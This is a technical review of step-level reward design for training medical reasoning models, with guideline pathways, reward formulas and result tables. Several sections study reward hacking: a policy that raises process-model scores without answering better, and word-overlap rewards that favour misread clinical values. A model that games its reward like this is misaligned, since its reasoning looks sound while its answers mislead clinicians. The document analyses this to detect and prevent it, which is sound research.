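One pathway comes from NICE's *Recent-onset chest pain of suspected cardiac origin* (2010), in a section NICE revised in 2016. The clinician first decides whether to suspect an acute coronary syndrome, and uses high-sensitivity troponin tests only if so. The clinician then rates the patient's risk of a heart attack with a validated tool. Patients at high or moderate risk have the high-sensitivity tests. Patients at low risk have a second test if the first is positive, but a first result below the limit of detection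 may be enough to rule out the type of heart attack that lacks the classic pattern on an electrocardiogram (ECG).

The other path comes from *SBC Guidelines on Unstable Angina and Non-ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, which Feitosa-Filho, Baracioli and colleagues (2015) wrote for the Brazilian Society of Cardiology. Clinicians classify how likely the syndrome is and measure markers of heart damage on arrival. If the first result is normal or only slightly raised, they measure again six to nine hours later. For patients who arrive within six hours of their first symptoms, they can consider a high-sensitivity troponin test together with a later marker.

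Bhatt and Zitnik treat these as two valid paths to the same answer, which is what they mean by *path multiplicity*. Let $V(x)$ be the set of valid paths for patient $x$, and $A(x,z)$ the set of answers compatible with that patient and path $z$. There is path multiplicity when at least two valid paths support the correct answer $y^*$:

$$\big|\{z \in V(x) : y^* \in A(x,z)\}\big| \geq 2.$$

The example also shows the *path–answer gap*: a valid path need not end in the answer. A path for one patient ends in an action, such as doing the test. The question is when to use the test, so a full answer must also cover the patients who don't need it. The gap can also arise when the question is about a single patient. The path for the 58-year-old woman with the recent hip replacement ends in CTPA, but an examiner might ask what to give her while she waits for the scan. A policy can therefore answer wrongly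 after a valid path, or correctly after an invalid one.

The two guidelines differ slightly. NICE recommends high-sensitivity tests for everyone at high or moderate risk. The Brazilian guideline recommends them only weakly, for patients who arrive early, and lists ordinary troponin and another marker, CK-MB mass, as the tests of choice. The society's newer edition, *Diretrizes da Sociedade Brasileira de Cardiologia sobre Angina Instável e Infarto Agudo* (2021), ranks troponin above CK-MB mass. A later Brazilian guideline, *Diretriz Brasileira de Atendimento à Dor Torácica na Unidade de Emergência* (2025), accepts a single high-sensitivity test for some low-risk patients, which brings it closer to NICE.

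The NICE and 2025 Brazilian guidelines can still lead to different next steps for the same patient. Suppose a low-risk man arrives an hour after his pain began, with a normal ECG and a first troponin below the limit of detection. Under the NICE recommendation for low-risk patients, the clinician can consider stopping there, although NICE also says to take the time since onset into account when interpreting the result. The Brazilian guideline requires at least three hours between the first symptoms and the test before relying on a single test, so he needs a second sample an hour or two later. A reward that accepts both pathways has to accept either next step, which isn't possible if the question has only one recorded answer.

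### How GUIDER computes the reward

GUIDER uses one model in two roles, with a different prompt for each. As the *controller*, the model proposes paths that a guideline might prescribe for the case. As the policy, it writes its own path and then the letter of its answer. The policy doesn't see the proposals, and neither prompt includes the guideline.

For each training case, the controller writes $M$ proposals, $z^{(1)}, \ldots, z^{(M)}$. The main experiments used four, with at most four steps each. A program then measures how much of the annotated reference path each proposal contains. If the reference path has $T$ steps and proposal $m$ contains $n_m$ of them, its *coverage score* is

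$$s_m = c\,\frac{n_m}{T},$$

where $c$ is a constant that sets the scale. A *softmax* turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_m = \frac{\exp(s_m/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp(s_j/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the best proposals dominate. Bhatt and Zitnik set it to 0.2, which favours them strongly.

The next step compares the policy's path $\hat{z}$ with each proposal by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of distinct words that both contain divided by the number that at least one contains. With $\text{Tok}(z)$ for the set of words in a path,

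$$J(\hat{z}, z^{(m)}) = \frac{|\text{Tok}(\hat{z}) \cap \text{Tok}(z^{(m)})|}{|\text{Tok}(\hat{z}) \cup \text{Tok}(z^{(m)})|}.$$

The process reward adds up the agreement with every proposal, multiplied by that proposal's weight and coverage. With $J_m$ for the similarity to proposal $m$,

$$R_{\text{proc}} = w_1 s_1 J_1 + w_2 s_2 J_2 + \cdots + w_M s_M J_M.$$

Finally comes the *answer gate*, which pays the process reward only for a correct answer. With an answer reward $R_{\text{ans}}$ of 1 or 0, the total is

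$$R = R_{\text{ans}} + \lambda\, R_{\text{ans}}\, R_{\text{proc}}.$$

Bhatt and Zitnik set $\lambda$ to 0.2. If $c$ is 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns between 1 and 1.2, so a good path can never make up for a wrong answer.

GRPO uses these rewards to compare four traces for each case. At the same time, the controller learns to predict each step $v_t^*$ of the reference path from the case and the steps before it:

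$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctrl}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q_\theta(v_t^* \mid x, v_{<t}^*).$$

Each update minimises the equally weighted sum of the GRPO loss and this loss. The controller and the policy share all their parameters $\theta$, so what the controller learns about guidelines can also change the policy. Only the policy is needed after training.

### How many paths can earn credit

The coverage score severely limits how many paths can earn credit, because it compares every proposal with the one annotated path. If the controller proposes a different but valid path, that path will have low coverage. Low coverage counts against the proposal twice, because it shrinks the proposal's weight and the agreement is also multiplied by it.

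Take two proposals with coverage of 1.0 and 0.5, and let $c$ be 1. Their weights are

$$w_1 = \frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+e^{2.5}} \approx 0.924, \qquad w_2 \approx 0.076.$$

Full agreement with the better-covered proposal adds 0.924 to the process reward, while full agreement with the other adds only 0.038 (0.076 × 0.5). A valid path that shares no step with the reference adds nothing. The paper doesn't give the value of $c$, but a larger value would increase the imbalance. At $c = 5$, nearly all the weight would go to the best proposal, and the process reward could be as large as the answer reward.

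Training also tends to make the proposals less varied, because each case has only one annotated path and the controller learns to reproduce it. A controller that learned this perfectly would propose the same path four times, and GUIDER would then only reward matching a single reference. In practice, random sampling keeps the proposals different, but the differences may be rewordings or mistakes as well as real alternatives.

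The main training data has few alternative pathways anyway. In MedGUIDE's cancer trees, only one route leads to each end point, and Li and colleagues made that end point the correct option, so the path–answer gap should be small too. Some gap remains because some options are nearly the same. In one question that Bhatt and Zitnik print, a woman's lung cancer has returned after two treatments and she is too ill for most others. Her path fits three of the seven options, all versions of palliative and supportive care with or without some chemotherapy or radiotherapy, but only one of them earns the reward.

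A weighted average would cause a different problem if the proposals actually followed different valid paths. If two proposals have equal coverage and the same number of distinct words, a trace that copies one of them gets the same reward as a trace that combines all the words of both. For example, if each proposal has three words and they share one, the copy has overlaps of 1 and 0.2, while the combined trace has an overlap of 0.6 with each. Both average 0.6. Using the highest overlap would favour the copy, but the program would first have to exclude paths meant for other kinds of patient.

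### Results on the cancer questions

Bhatt and Zitnik trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 10,466 examples from MedGUIDE and a second collection of guideline questions. The table shows the results on MedGUIDE questions held out from training.

| Training of Qwen3-14B | Accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| SFT on answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| SFT on answers, then GRPO with the answer reward | 80.1 | 54.5 |
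| SFT on answers and paths | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| SFT on answers and paths, then GRPO with the answer reward and a single-path reward | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Accuracy weights each question by $1 - 1/k$, where $k$ is the number of options, so a two-option question counts for 0.5 and a five-option question for 0.8. GPT-5.4 scored adherence from 0 to 5 by comparing the policy's path with the annotated one. The paper doesn't explain how these scores became the published figures of 47 to 74, which are probably percentages of the maximum. If so, GUIDER's 73.5 is about 3.7 out of 5. A score of 3 means that the path misses an important criterion, branch or action, and 4 means that it has only minor omissions.

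Training on answers alone raised accuracy by almost 26 points but adherence by only 6. Adding the paths to SFT raised adherence by another 18 points but lowered accuracy by 14. The two scores can also diverge in other models. Meditron-3-8B, a medical model, scored 62.3 for adherence but only 34.7 for accuracy.

Bhatt and Zitnik attribute the lost accuracy to the path–answer gap, but this is hard to reconcile with a benchmark in which the path leads straight to the correct option. A simpler explanation might be that SFT trains the model to predict every word of its target. When the target is just an answer, all the training goes into getting the answer right, but when a path comes first, the answer letter is a small part of the text the model learns to predict. A policy that writes its path first may also commit to a wrong branch before it answers.

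GUIDER has the best score in both columns, but its 14.3-point lead in accuracy over the single-path reward comes mostly from a better starting model. GUIDER started from the model trained only on answers, which already scored 78.0, and gained 4.5 points. The single-path run started from the model trained on answers and paths, which scored 64.0, and gained 4.2.

The improvement in adherence is much larger, from 53.1 to 73.5. But GUIDER's controller, which shares its parameters with the policy, was learning the reference paths throughout, and SFT on those paths had already produced an adherence of 71.3. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the controller's training rather than from the reward. The paper has no run that keeps the controller's loss but drops the process reward, and none that drops the answer gate, so we can't tell how much the reward or the gate contributes.

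The paper does test the number of proposals.

| Proposals per case | Accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.1 | 70.2 |
| 2 | 80.3 | 72.5 |
| 4 | 82.5 | 73.5 |
| 6 | 82.4 | 74.1 |
| 8 | 82.3 | 74.5 |

Four proposals clearly work better than one. Bhatt and Zitnik take this as a sign that a small set of proposals captures the variety of valid paths, but more proposals also raise the chance that one of them closely copies the annotated path. If each proposal independently had a 40% chance of copying it closely, at least one of four would do so 87% of the time, and the softmax would then give that proposal most of the weight. To separate the two explanations, we would need a run from GUIDER's starting point that kept the controller's training but directly rewarded agreement with the annotated path.

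With one proposal, accuracy was slightly lower than at the start of training and 3 points lower than with the answer reward alone. The gate evidently doesn't guarantee that path supervision is harmless.

The length of the proposals also matters. Accuracy was 77.2 and adherence 68.5 with a limit of two steps, 82.3 and 74.5 with four, and 80.5 and 72.8 with eight. The four-step scores match those for eight proposals on every benchmark, so this test probably used eight proposals. A limit of four seems to suit these questions, but a proposal could then fully cover a six-step reference path only if the controller combined several conditions into one step.

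None of these tests can show whether GUIDER handles several valid paths well, because the adherence judge also compares each trace with a single annotated path. A policy that took another valid path would probably score lower. The judge is also given the correct option and the policy's answer. It is instructed to focus on the path, but a correct answer could still raise the score it gives.

It is also unclear how new the test questions were, because the paper doesn't report whether any tree or path appeared only in the test. MedGUIDE has about 141 questions per tree, and if no tree or path was held out, a policy could do well by memorising the trees. Li and colleagues found that putting the right tree in the prompt raised the larger Qwen3 models' scores from about 54% to over 70% without training. GUIDER's score of 82.5 without a tree in the prompt suggests that the policy has learned much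 of the trees' content, along with the style of the questions.

### Results on other benchmarks

Tests on other material should therefore be more informative. AMEGA-LLM has open-ended questions about clinical cases and awards points for meeting set criteria. RealMedQA compares responses with NICE recommendations, and CancerGUIDE involves choosing treatment for patients with lung cancer. GPT-5.4 graded the responses on all three.

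| Model | AMEGA-LLM, out of 50 | RealMedQA, out of 5 | CancerGUIDE, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 17.2 | 1.62 | 1.71 |
| Qwen3-14B, answers only | 20.5 | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| Qwen3-14B, answers and single path | 19.1 | 1.85 | 1.82 |
| Qwen3-14B with GUIDER | 22.3 | 1.90 | 2.40 |
| Gemma4-12B with GUIDER | 20.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

(The second and third rows include both SFT and GRPO.)

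The Qwen version of GUIDER beats GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable general model from OpenAI, on MedGUIDE by 82.5 to 70.0 in accuracy and 73.5 to 67.2 in adherence, but GPT-5.6 Sol scores much higher on RealMedQA. GUIDER's 1.90 on RealMedQA is also low in absolute terms, since a 2 on the judge's scale means "weakly related", with important parts missing or unsupported. The gain over training on answers alone is only 0.09, about as large as the variation between runs with different random seeds.

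On every benchmark, GUIDER also beat CRPO, MRPO and FaithMed, which use other kinds of process reward. With Qwen, however, it led the best of them by only 0.1 on both RealMedQA and CancerGUIDE.

The improvement on CancerGUIDE is the most impressive of the three, but this benchmark is close to the training material. For *CancerGUIDE*, Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025) had 13 oncologists trace the notes of 121 patients with non-small cell lung cancer through the NCCN decision tree. MedGUIDE's trees also come from the NCCN, and some cover this cancer, so GUIDER may well have trained on part of the guideline that the test uses.

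Unell and colleagues chose expert tracing over the treatments patients had received, because real treatment also depends on factors such as patients' preferences and drug availability. They scored the path and the final treatment separately, and avoided an LLM judge for the path because it would make the scores less consistent. Bhatt and Zitnik's CancerGUIDE score comes from a judge and mainly measures whether the final recommendation is equivalent to the reference, so it gives little information about the path. Bhatt and Zitnik may also have used different patients, because Unell and colleagues couldn't release the real notes and published synthetic cases instead.

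### Different findings, same words

The agreement score has a weakness that would matter even with perfect proposals. Before comparing two paths, GUIDER removes punctuation, common words such as "the", and anything of one or two characters. This deletes symbols such as > and ≤, the terms "PE", "CT" and "no", and most clinical numbers. "Wells > 4" and "Wells ≤ 4" both become "wells", and "no contrast allergy" becomes identical to "contrast allergy".

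Suppose a patient with suspected PE has a Wells score of 6 and an eGFR of 82, and the correct answer is CTPA. (NICE's kidney threshold uses creatinine clearance, but this example uses eGFR for brevity.) The controller makes two proposals. The first is "Wells 6, eGFR 82, CTPA", with a coverage of 1.0, and the second has a coverage of 0.5. The policy misreads the record and writes "Wells 3, eGFR 28, CTPA". Neither value supports CTPA, because a score of 3 calls for a D-dimer test first and an eGFR of 28 would be a reason to consider a different scan. But after the deletions, the policy's path contains the same three words as the first proposal: "wells", "egfr" and "ctpa".

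A second trace uses the correct values but describes them in different words. Suppose the overlaps are as in the table, with $c = 1$, $\tau = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.2$.

| Invented trace | Overlap with the full-coverage proposal | Overlap with the half-coverage proposal | Process reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread values, same words | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.19 |
| Correct values, other words | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 1.08 |

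For the misread trace, the calculation is

$$R = 1 + 0.2\,(0.924 \times 1.0 \times 1.0 + 0.076 \times 0.5 \times 0.5) \approx 1.19.$$

The answer gate makes no difference because both answers are correct. The sound trace could do even worse if it read "High clinical probability, kidneys fine, CT pulmonary angiogram", because it would then share no words with the better proposal.

GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so a gap of 0.11 can have as much effect as a full point for the answer. When all four answers in a group are correct, the process reward alone determines which traces training reinforces, however small $\lambda$ is. If two of those traces are misread and two are sound, the misread traces get an advantage of +1 and the sound ones −1, the same values that two right and two wrong answers would produce under an answer reward. A policy that is right 80% of the time would get all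 four answers right in about 41% of groups, and more often if some cases are easier than others.

Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge that word overlap can miss equivalent steps written in different terms, as happens with the sound trace. They don't discuss the opposite error, counting different findings as the same, which is probably more dangerous. They suggest comparing meanings instead of words, or using matches that clinicians have validated. Comparing meanings should help with rewording, but a model may still rate two phrases as very similar when they differ only in a number. The path measure in CancerGUIDE counts shared nodes of the decision tree, so it would treat "Wells above 4" and "Wells of 4 or fewer" as different items. To use this measure, the policy would have to name the nodes, and a separate check would still have to compare the values with the patient's record.

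Bhatt and Zitnik also acknowledge that the shared controller is a limitation. They chose this design because the untrained model had little knowledge of the guidelines, but it means that the controller and the policy can make the same mistake. For example, both might call for a D-dimer in every patient with suspected PE. A proposal with that extra step can still have full coverage, because the coverage score doesn't penalize additions. A trace with the same unnecessary step then agrees with the proposal more closely than a trace without it, and earns a higher reward. Bhatt and Zitnik suggest a separate controller with better knowledge of guidelines.

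They also note that their training data comes mostly from oncology, that several of their measures depend on LLM judges, and that only clinicians can assess whether the policy is safe. Even within oncology, the word filter could cause problems because it deletes both "II" and "IV". This makes "stage II" and "stage IV" the same word, although surgeons can often remove a stage II cancer, while a stage IV cancer has usually spread to distant organs.

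## Using step rewards in reinforcement learning

A scorer that judges steps well can still produce a worse policy if training uses its scores badly. Designers must decide whether the policy should first imitate example traces, whether to reward single steps or the whole trace, how to combine the process reward with the answer reward, and when to stop training. The clinical evidence on these choices comes from exam questions and questions about medical images. The best evidence on reward hacking comes from mathematics, and some useful results come from chess and artificial puzzles.

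Nearly all of this work uses GRPO. If the $G$ traces for a case earn total rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_G$, the advantage of trace $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}.$$

Training makes every word of a trace more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of $A_i$. It therefore discourages a correct step in a poor trace along with the rest. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that case.

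### Whether to imitate first

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative comparison. Its policy can search a collection of medical texts before answering, and an LLM judge scores the policy's reasoning on criteria that clinicians helped design. The criteria cover five parts of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. This reward involves the same choices as a pathway reward, but it isn't one, because the judge has no reference path for the patient.

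The team trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Some runs began with SFT on correct traces from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average accuracy over seven medical benchmarks.

| Reward (accuracy, %) | 1.7B | 1.7B after SFT | 4B | 4B after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.6 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 54.2 |
| Answer reward only | 41.0 | 46.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 |
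| Answer reward and whole-trace process reward | 41.5 | 43.8 | 56.8 | 57.1 |
| Answer reward and step rewards | 47.8 | 47.1 | 61.2 | 59.5 |

Imitation training (SFT) improved every run except the two with step rewards, which it made slightly worse. The paper's headline gain of 5.8 points over the answer reward is the average without SFT. After SFT, the gains from step rewards were only 1.1 and 2.1 points. Perhaps SFT and step rewards teach the model some of the same habits.

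The effect of imitation differed greatly between tasks. With step rewards, imitation raised the smaller model's accuracy on medical calculations from 33.2% to 56.2%, but lowered its MedQA accuracy from 61.4% to 53.5%. Many guideline paths include a calculation like the Wells score, so imitation may be more useful for them than it was on average. In *Clinical-R1*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also found that imitation, used with their process reward, raised accuracy slightly, from 52.4% to 53.1% on MedQA and from 55.1% to 58.1% on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

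Imitation can also help when the policy almost never succeeds. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, trained three small Qwen models on two kinds of artificial puzzle. In one, the model works out the price of a dish from a chain of up to 14 price comparisons. Half of these questions lack a necessary link, so the right answer is "Unknown". When rewarded only for their answers, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time and scored 50%. All the traces in a group then earned the same reward, so training could not correct this.

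Liu and colleagues' solution, ANCHOR, adds a known correct trace to each group of five sampled ones. If the sampled traces all earn 0 and the added trace earns 1, the added trace has an advantage of 2.24 and the others have −0.45 each, so the policy moves towards the correct trace. Accuracy rose to 61% to 99%, depending on the model, compared with 51% to 61% for SFT followed by GRPO. A guideline program could supply such traces for clinical cases, since it can execute the correct path for any sampled patient, but the policy would then favour that path over other valid ones.

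### Rewarding each step or the whole trace

In the FaithMed table, a process reward for the whole trace had almost no effect without SFT and lowered accuracy after SFT. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to steps being rewarded or penalised for things they didn't cause. If a policy finds the right page on the Wells score and then misapplies the D-dimer rule, a whole-trace score would penalise the correct search because of the later error.

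FaithMed avoids this by judging each step only on the criteria that apply to it. The opening step has to ask a clear question, and a search has to acquire relevant evidence. A step that follows a search has to appraise and apply what the search found, and the step that gives the answer has to assess the decision. Each step then competes with steps that other traces took in similar situations, with similar evidence in front of them. If $r^P_{i,k}$ is the score for step $k$ of trace $i$ and $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of scores for comparable steps, its process advantage is

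$$A^P_{i,k} = \frac{r^P_{i,k} - \text{mean}(\mathcal{G})}{\text{std}(\mathcal{G}) + \epsilon},$$

where the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A step with no close counterpart is compared only with itself and gets an advantage of zero, which probably happens more often late in a trace, when the searches have diverged. Comparing similar steps helped little when the scores still came from the whole trace, so most of the benefit seems to come from giving each step its own score.

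The larger model went from meeting 23% of the criteria for applying evidence to meeting 41%, and from 9% to 19% for assessing the decision. Training rewarded these criteria, so some of the improvement could come from learning what the judge scores highly. In one of the paper's examples, the FaithMed model appears to apply the retrieved evidence better than the untrained model, but that evidence seems to have been out of date. A 12-year-old has four numb patches of skin from leprosy. The untrained model chooses the three-drug treatment for the form with many lesions, while the FaithMed model applies that form's minimum of six lesions and chooses two drugs. The World Health Organization has recommended all three drugs for both forms since 2018, but the criteria reward applying the retrieved evidence to the patient.

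*Breaking Failure Cascades* describes a different way to treat steps separately. Its method, MRPO, trains models to answer open-ended questions about medical images. An analysis of four models had found that the earlier the first invalid step came, the more often the final answer was wrong. MRPO therefore penalises early errors most. If the answer is wrong, step $k$ of $K$ gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_{i,k} = \begin{cases} -\exp\!\left(1 - \frac{k-1}{K-1}\right)|A_i| & \text{if the step is invalid,} \\ +|A_i| & \text{if the step is valid.} \end{cases}$$

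In a five-step trace with a wrong answer and $|A_i| = 1$, an invalid second step gets −2.12, an invalid last step gets −1 and a valid step gets +1. If the answer is right, every step keeps the ordinary advantage. Oddly, the valid steps of a very bad trace get a larger positive advantage than those of a mediocre one, because $|A_i|$ is largest for the traces furthest from the group's average.

The judge, GPT-5-mini, is given the correct answer and a reference explanation. It accepts a step that agrees with the explanation or helps to reach the answer by another route, which sensibly allows for several valid paths. Over eight benchmarks, MRPO's average accuracy was 0.40 to 1.10 points higher than ordinary GRPO's, depending on the model. The GRPO runs were trained "under identical conditions", which suggests that they also received the process reward. If so, the gain comes from weighting errors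 by position, and we can't tell how much the step scores contributed.

The change in the reasoning looks much larger. The first invalid step fell in the first 40% of the trace in 58.6% of cases before training, 21.6% after GRPO and 13.4% after MRPO. But the judge that located these steps also supplied the reward, using the same criteria. MRPO also delayed many errors instead of removing them, since the share of first errors in the last 30% of the trace rose from 12.3% to 46.5%.

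MRPO can also miss errors because of how it judges whether an answer is right. During training, it combines word overlap with a measure of similarity in meaning and accepts any answer that scores above 0.6. Suppose the correct answer is "right pneumothorax" and the policy writes "left pneumothorax". Word overlap contributes 0.25, so the answer passes if the similarity measure exceeds 0.7, which seems likely for two such similar phrases. The step that placed the pneumothorax on the wrong side would then not receive the extra penalty.

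### Combining the process reward with the answer reward

The simplest approach is to add the process reward to the answer reward. An answer gate, as in GUIDER, gives the process reward only when the answer is correct. A third option uses process scores only to break ties between traces with the same answer reward. VeriGate, a method from mathematics, does this for groups in which every answer is wrong. The table shows what the process reward contributes under each rule.

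| Rule | Some answers right | All answers right | All answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Helps to rank all the traces | Decides the ranking | Decides the ranking |
| Answer gate | Helps to rank the correct traces | Decides the ranking | Nothing |
| VeriGate | Nothing | Nothing | Decides the ranking |

Adding the process reward to the outcome reward can score a wrong answer above a right one if the process reward is large enough. Giving the process reward only when the final answer is correct prevents this, but the policy then learns nothing from cases it always gets wrong, where guidance might help most.

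GRPO's normalisation can cancel the effect of giving the process reward a small weight. In an invented example, a correct answer earns 1 plus a process reward of at most 0.2, and a wrong answer earns 0.

| Group of four traces | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct, two wrong | 1.19, 1.08, 0, 0 | 1.09, 0.90, −1.00, −1.00 |
| All four correct | 1.19, 1.08, 1.05, 1.12 | 1.53, −0.57, −1.14, 0.19 |

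The traces that earn 1.19 and 1.08 appear in both groups. In the mixed group, their advantages are close together, and training reinforces both. When all four answers are correct, the same 0.11 gap in reward becomes a 2.10 gap in advantage, and training discourages the trace that earns 1.08 even though its answer is correct. Halving the weight of the process reward would not change the advantages in this group, because the differences in reward and the standard deviation would both halve.

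As the policy improves, all four traces are right in more of the groups, rising from about 41% of groups at 80% accuracy to about 81% at 95%. A small process weight therefore does not keep the process reward's influence small once most answers are right.

Gu and colleagues tried to keep accuracy dominant by multiplying the answer reward by 10. Their method, CRPO, adds 1 point if the response separates intuitive reasoning, analytical reasoning and conclusion in the required format, 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the reasoning, and up to 0.5 for staying in the right language and on topic, for a maximum of 12. Suppose all five traces in a group are correct, but one earns 11.5 instead of 12 because its conclusion doesn't refer back to the reasoning. Its advantage is −2, and the other four each get +0.5. If that trace had met every format rule but given a wrong answer, it would have earned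 2 points, and its advantage would still have been −2. The factor of 10 makes no difference to the advantages in either group.

CRPO nonetheless worked better than GRPO with rewards only for the answer and a general format. Without SFT, Qwen2.5-3B scored 52.4% on MedQA with CRPO and 50.4% with GRPO. On MedMCQA, it scored 55.1% with CRPO and 49.9% with GRPO. But CRPO's rules check structure, so the invented wrong-branch trace about the woman with the hip replacement could earn full process reward if it stated its D-dimer argument and referred to it in the conclusion. LLM judges counted 1.06 unsupported or invented claims per MedQA response after CRPO, compared with 1.21 after GRPO and 0.69 before training. The number of sound medical claims also rose after CRPO. Both counts could have risen because the responses got longer.

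FaithMed limits the process reward's influence by normalising the two rewards separately before adding them:

$$A_{i,k} = A^O_i + 0.05\,A^P_{i,k}.$$

Here $A^O_i$ is the advantage from the answer reward alone. If we apply this to the group of four correct traces, treating each trace as a single step, $A^O_i$ is zero and the largest advantage falls from 1.53 to 0.08. The small weight now keeps the step rewards' influence small compared with the answer advantages in other groups, which makes it easier to control. However, separate normalisation may not improve accuracy by itself. *Breaking Failure Cascades* also tested GDPO, another method that normalises rewards separately, and GDPO's average beat ordinary GRPO's for only one of the four models.

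### What happens when PRM scores replace the answer

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems to test what happens when a policy optimises PRM scores directly. In one run, the reward was the product of the PRM's step scores, with no answer reward. The VeriGate method uses the answer reward whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers, and uses the PRM only if every answer is wrong. The table shows results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with averages calculated from the published scores.

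| Reward (accuracy, %) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 71.1 | 39.8 | 24.8 |
| Product of PRM scores only | 31.2 | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Product of PRM scores, used only if all answers are wrong | 71.0 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step rewards without its gate | 67.7 | 34.0 | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.8 |

This model's performance collapsed when the product replaced the answer reward, and the gate restored nearly all of it. The 7-billion-parameter model lost only about 1 point on average with the product alone. Its training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited how far it could drift.

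The gains over the answer reward are smaller than they look in the paper. Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger, but the average scores rise by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. Most of the 12% comes from one extra problem solved on AIME, a 30-problem contest, which raised the score from 6.67% to 10.00%.

VeriGate's step rewards could also let the policy gain by padding a wrong trace with mediocre steps. Each step's reward is the sum of its own PRM score and the scores of all later steps, so that a step gets credit for making good later steps possible. The opening step of a trace with six steps at 0.5 therefore gets 3.0, while the opening step of a trace with three steps at 0.9 gets only 2.7. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to all these sums would not change the advantages, but this does not cover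 a PRM that scores every step higher, because the sums then rise most where many steps remain.

VeriGate's gate opens often in mathematics, where the smaller model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH training problems before training. It would open much less often on multiple-choice medical questions, because a policy that guesses among four options gets all eight attempts wrong only about 10% of the time. Some of the policy's correct answers would be lucky guesses, and VeriGate would reinforce them as if they came from sound reasoning.

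### Adding rewards for claims a program can check

Summing rewards can work well when the process reward comes from exact checks. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* reports results for its claim-checking method, verifiable process supervision (VPS). The policy was Qwen3-8B for chess and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. "Consistency" is the share of cases in which the policy's answer agrees with its reasoning.

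| Training (%) | Chess, best move | Chess, consistency | GSM8K, answers | GSM8K, arithmetic | GSM8K, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 21.2 | 96.1 | 44.6 | 63.8 | 82.1 |
| SFT, then answer reward | 53.4 | 72.1 | 76.0 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| SFT, then VPS | 53.6 | 97.8 | 76.3 | 90.5 | 88.9 |

VPS barely changed the accuracy of the answers but greatly improved the reasoning, so a comparison based on accuracy alone would have missed the benefit. The answer reward also made the policies less consistent than they were after SFT, which matters if a clinician will read the reasoning before acting on the answer.

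VPS keeps a running average of how well the policy does on each kind of claim and shifts weight to the kinds with the most room for improvement. In chess, when the policy started with strong chess knowledge, this reduced errors in estimating the chance of winning by 15% compared with fixed weights. For suspected pulmonary embolism, once the policy had mastered adding up the Wells score, weight would shift to harder steps such as checking for obstacles to CTPA. But if a step stayed hard because its reference labels were unreliable, as they might be for the Wells item on alternative diagnoses, training would concentrate on the noisiest part of the reward.

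### When to stop

There is little direct evidence on when to stop training, but the mathematics experiments suggest watching for PRM reward that rises without a matching rise in correct answers. Agrawal and colleagues followed training on problems that the smaller model had previously failed on every attempt. When they optimised the product of PRM scores, the PRM reward rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed near zero. That alone doesn't prove reward hacking, because the answers barely improved under the other methods either.

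Scores from a second PRM, not used in training, give stronger evidence. The policy that optimised the product scored 0.51 with the training PRM but 0.03 with the second. VeriGate's policy scored 0.20 and 0.14, and its share of correct answers was almost the same as the other policy's. The wrong traces that earned high PRM scores also tended to be longer and to repeat certain stylistic words.

Even so, the policy that optimised the product did learn something useful. After training on the hard MATH problems, it reached 64.5% on GSM8K, while a policy trained on the answer reward alone reached 49.4%, probably because the latter had almost no correct answers to learn from. Reward hacking and useful learning can therefore happen in the same run, so a rising benchmark score doesn't rule out hacking.

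Reasoning can also get worse while accuracy is still rising. In the chess experiments, three LLM judges gave slightly lower marks for reasoning to the most accurate version of a policy trained on the answer reward alone than to an earlier version. For the model based on Llama, the overall mark fell from 2.41 to 2.27 out of 5, while accuracy rose by less than 1 point.

Designers can reasonably save the policy regularly and track both held-out accuracy and step scores from a checker that training doesn't use. If the training reward keeps rising while these two measures stall, further training is probably teaching the policy to raise its score without reasoning better. It also helps to track how many groups contain only correct answers. Once most groups do, designers can switch to harder cases or normalise the process reward separately.

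### When step rewards add something

Liu and colleagues tried many process rewards on their puzzles, and none worked for any of the three models on either task. They divided traces into steps by sentences, line breaks or explicit markers. They rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately in some runs and blended the two rewards in others. The scores came from an LLM judge, from rules that matched intermediate values, or from how uncertain the policy was about its next word. They give no figures, so we can't tell how close any attempt came to working.

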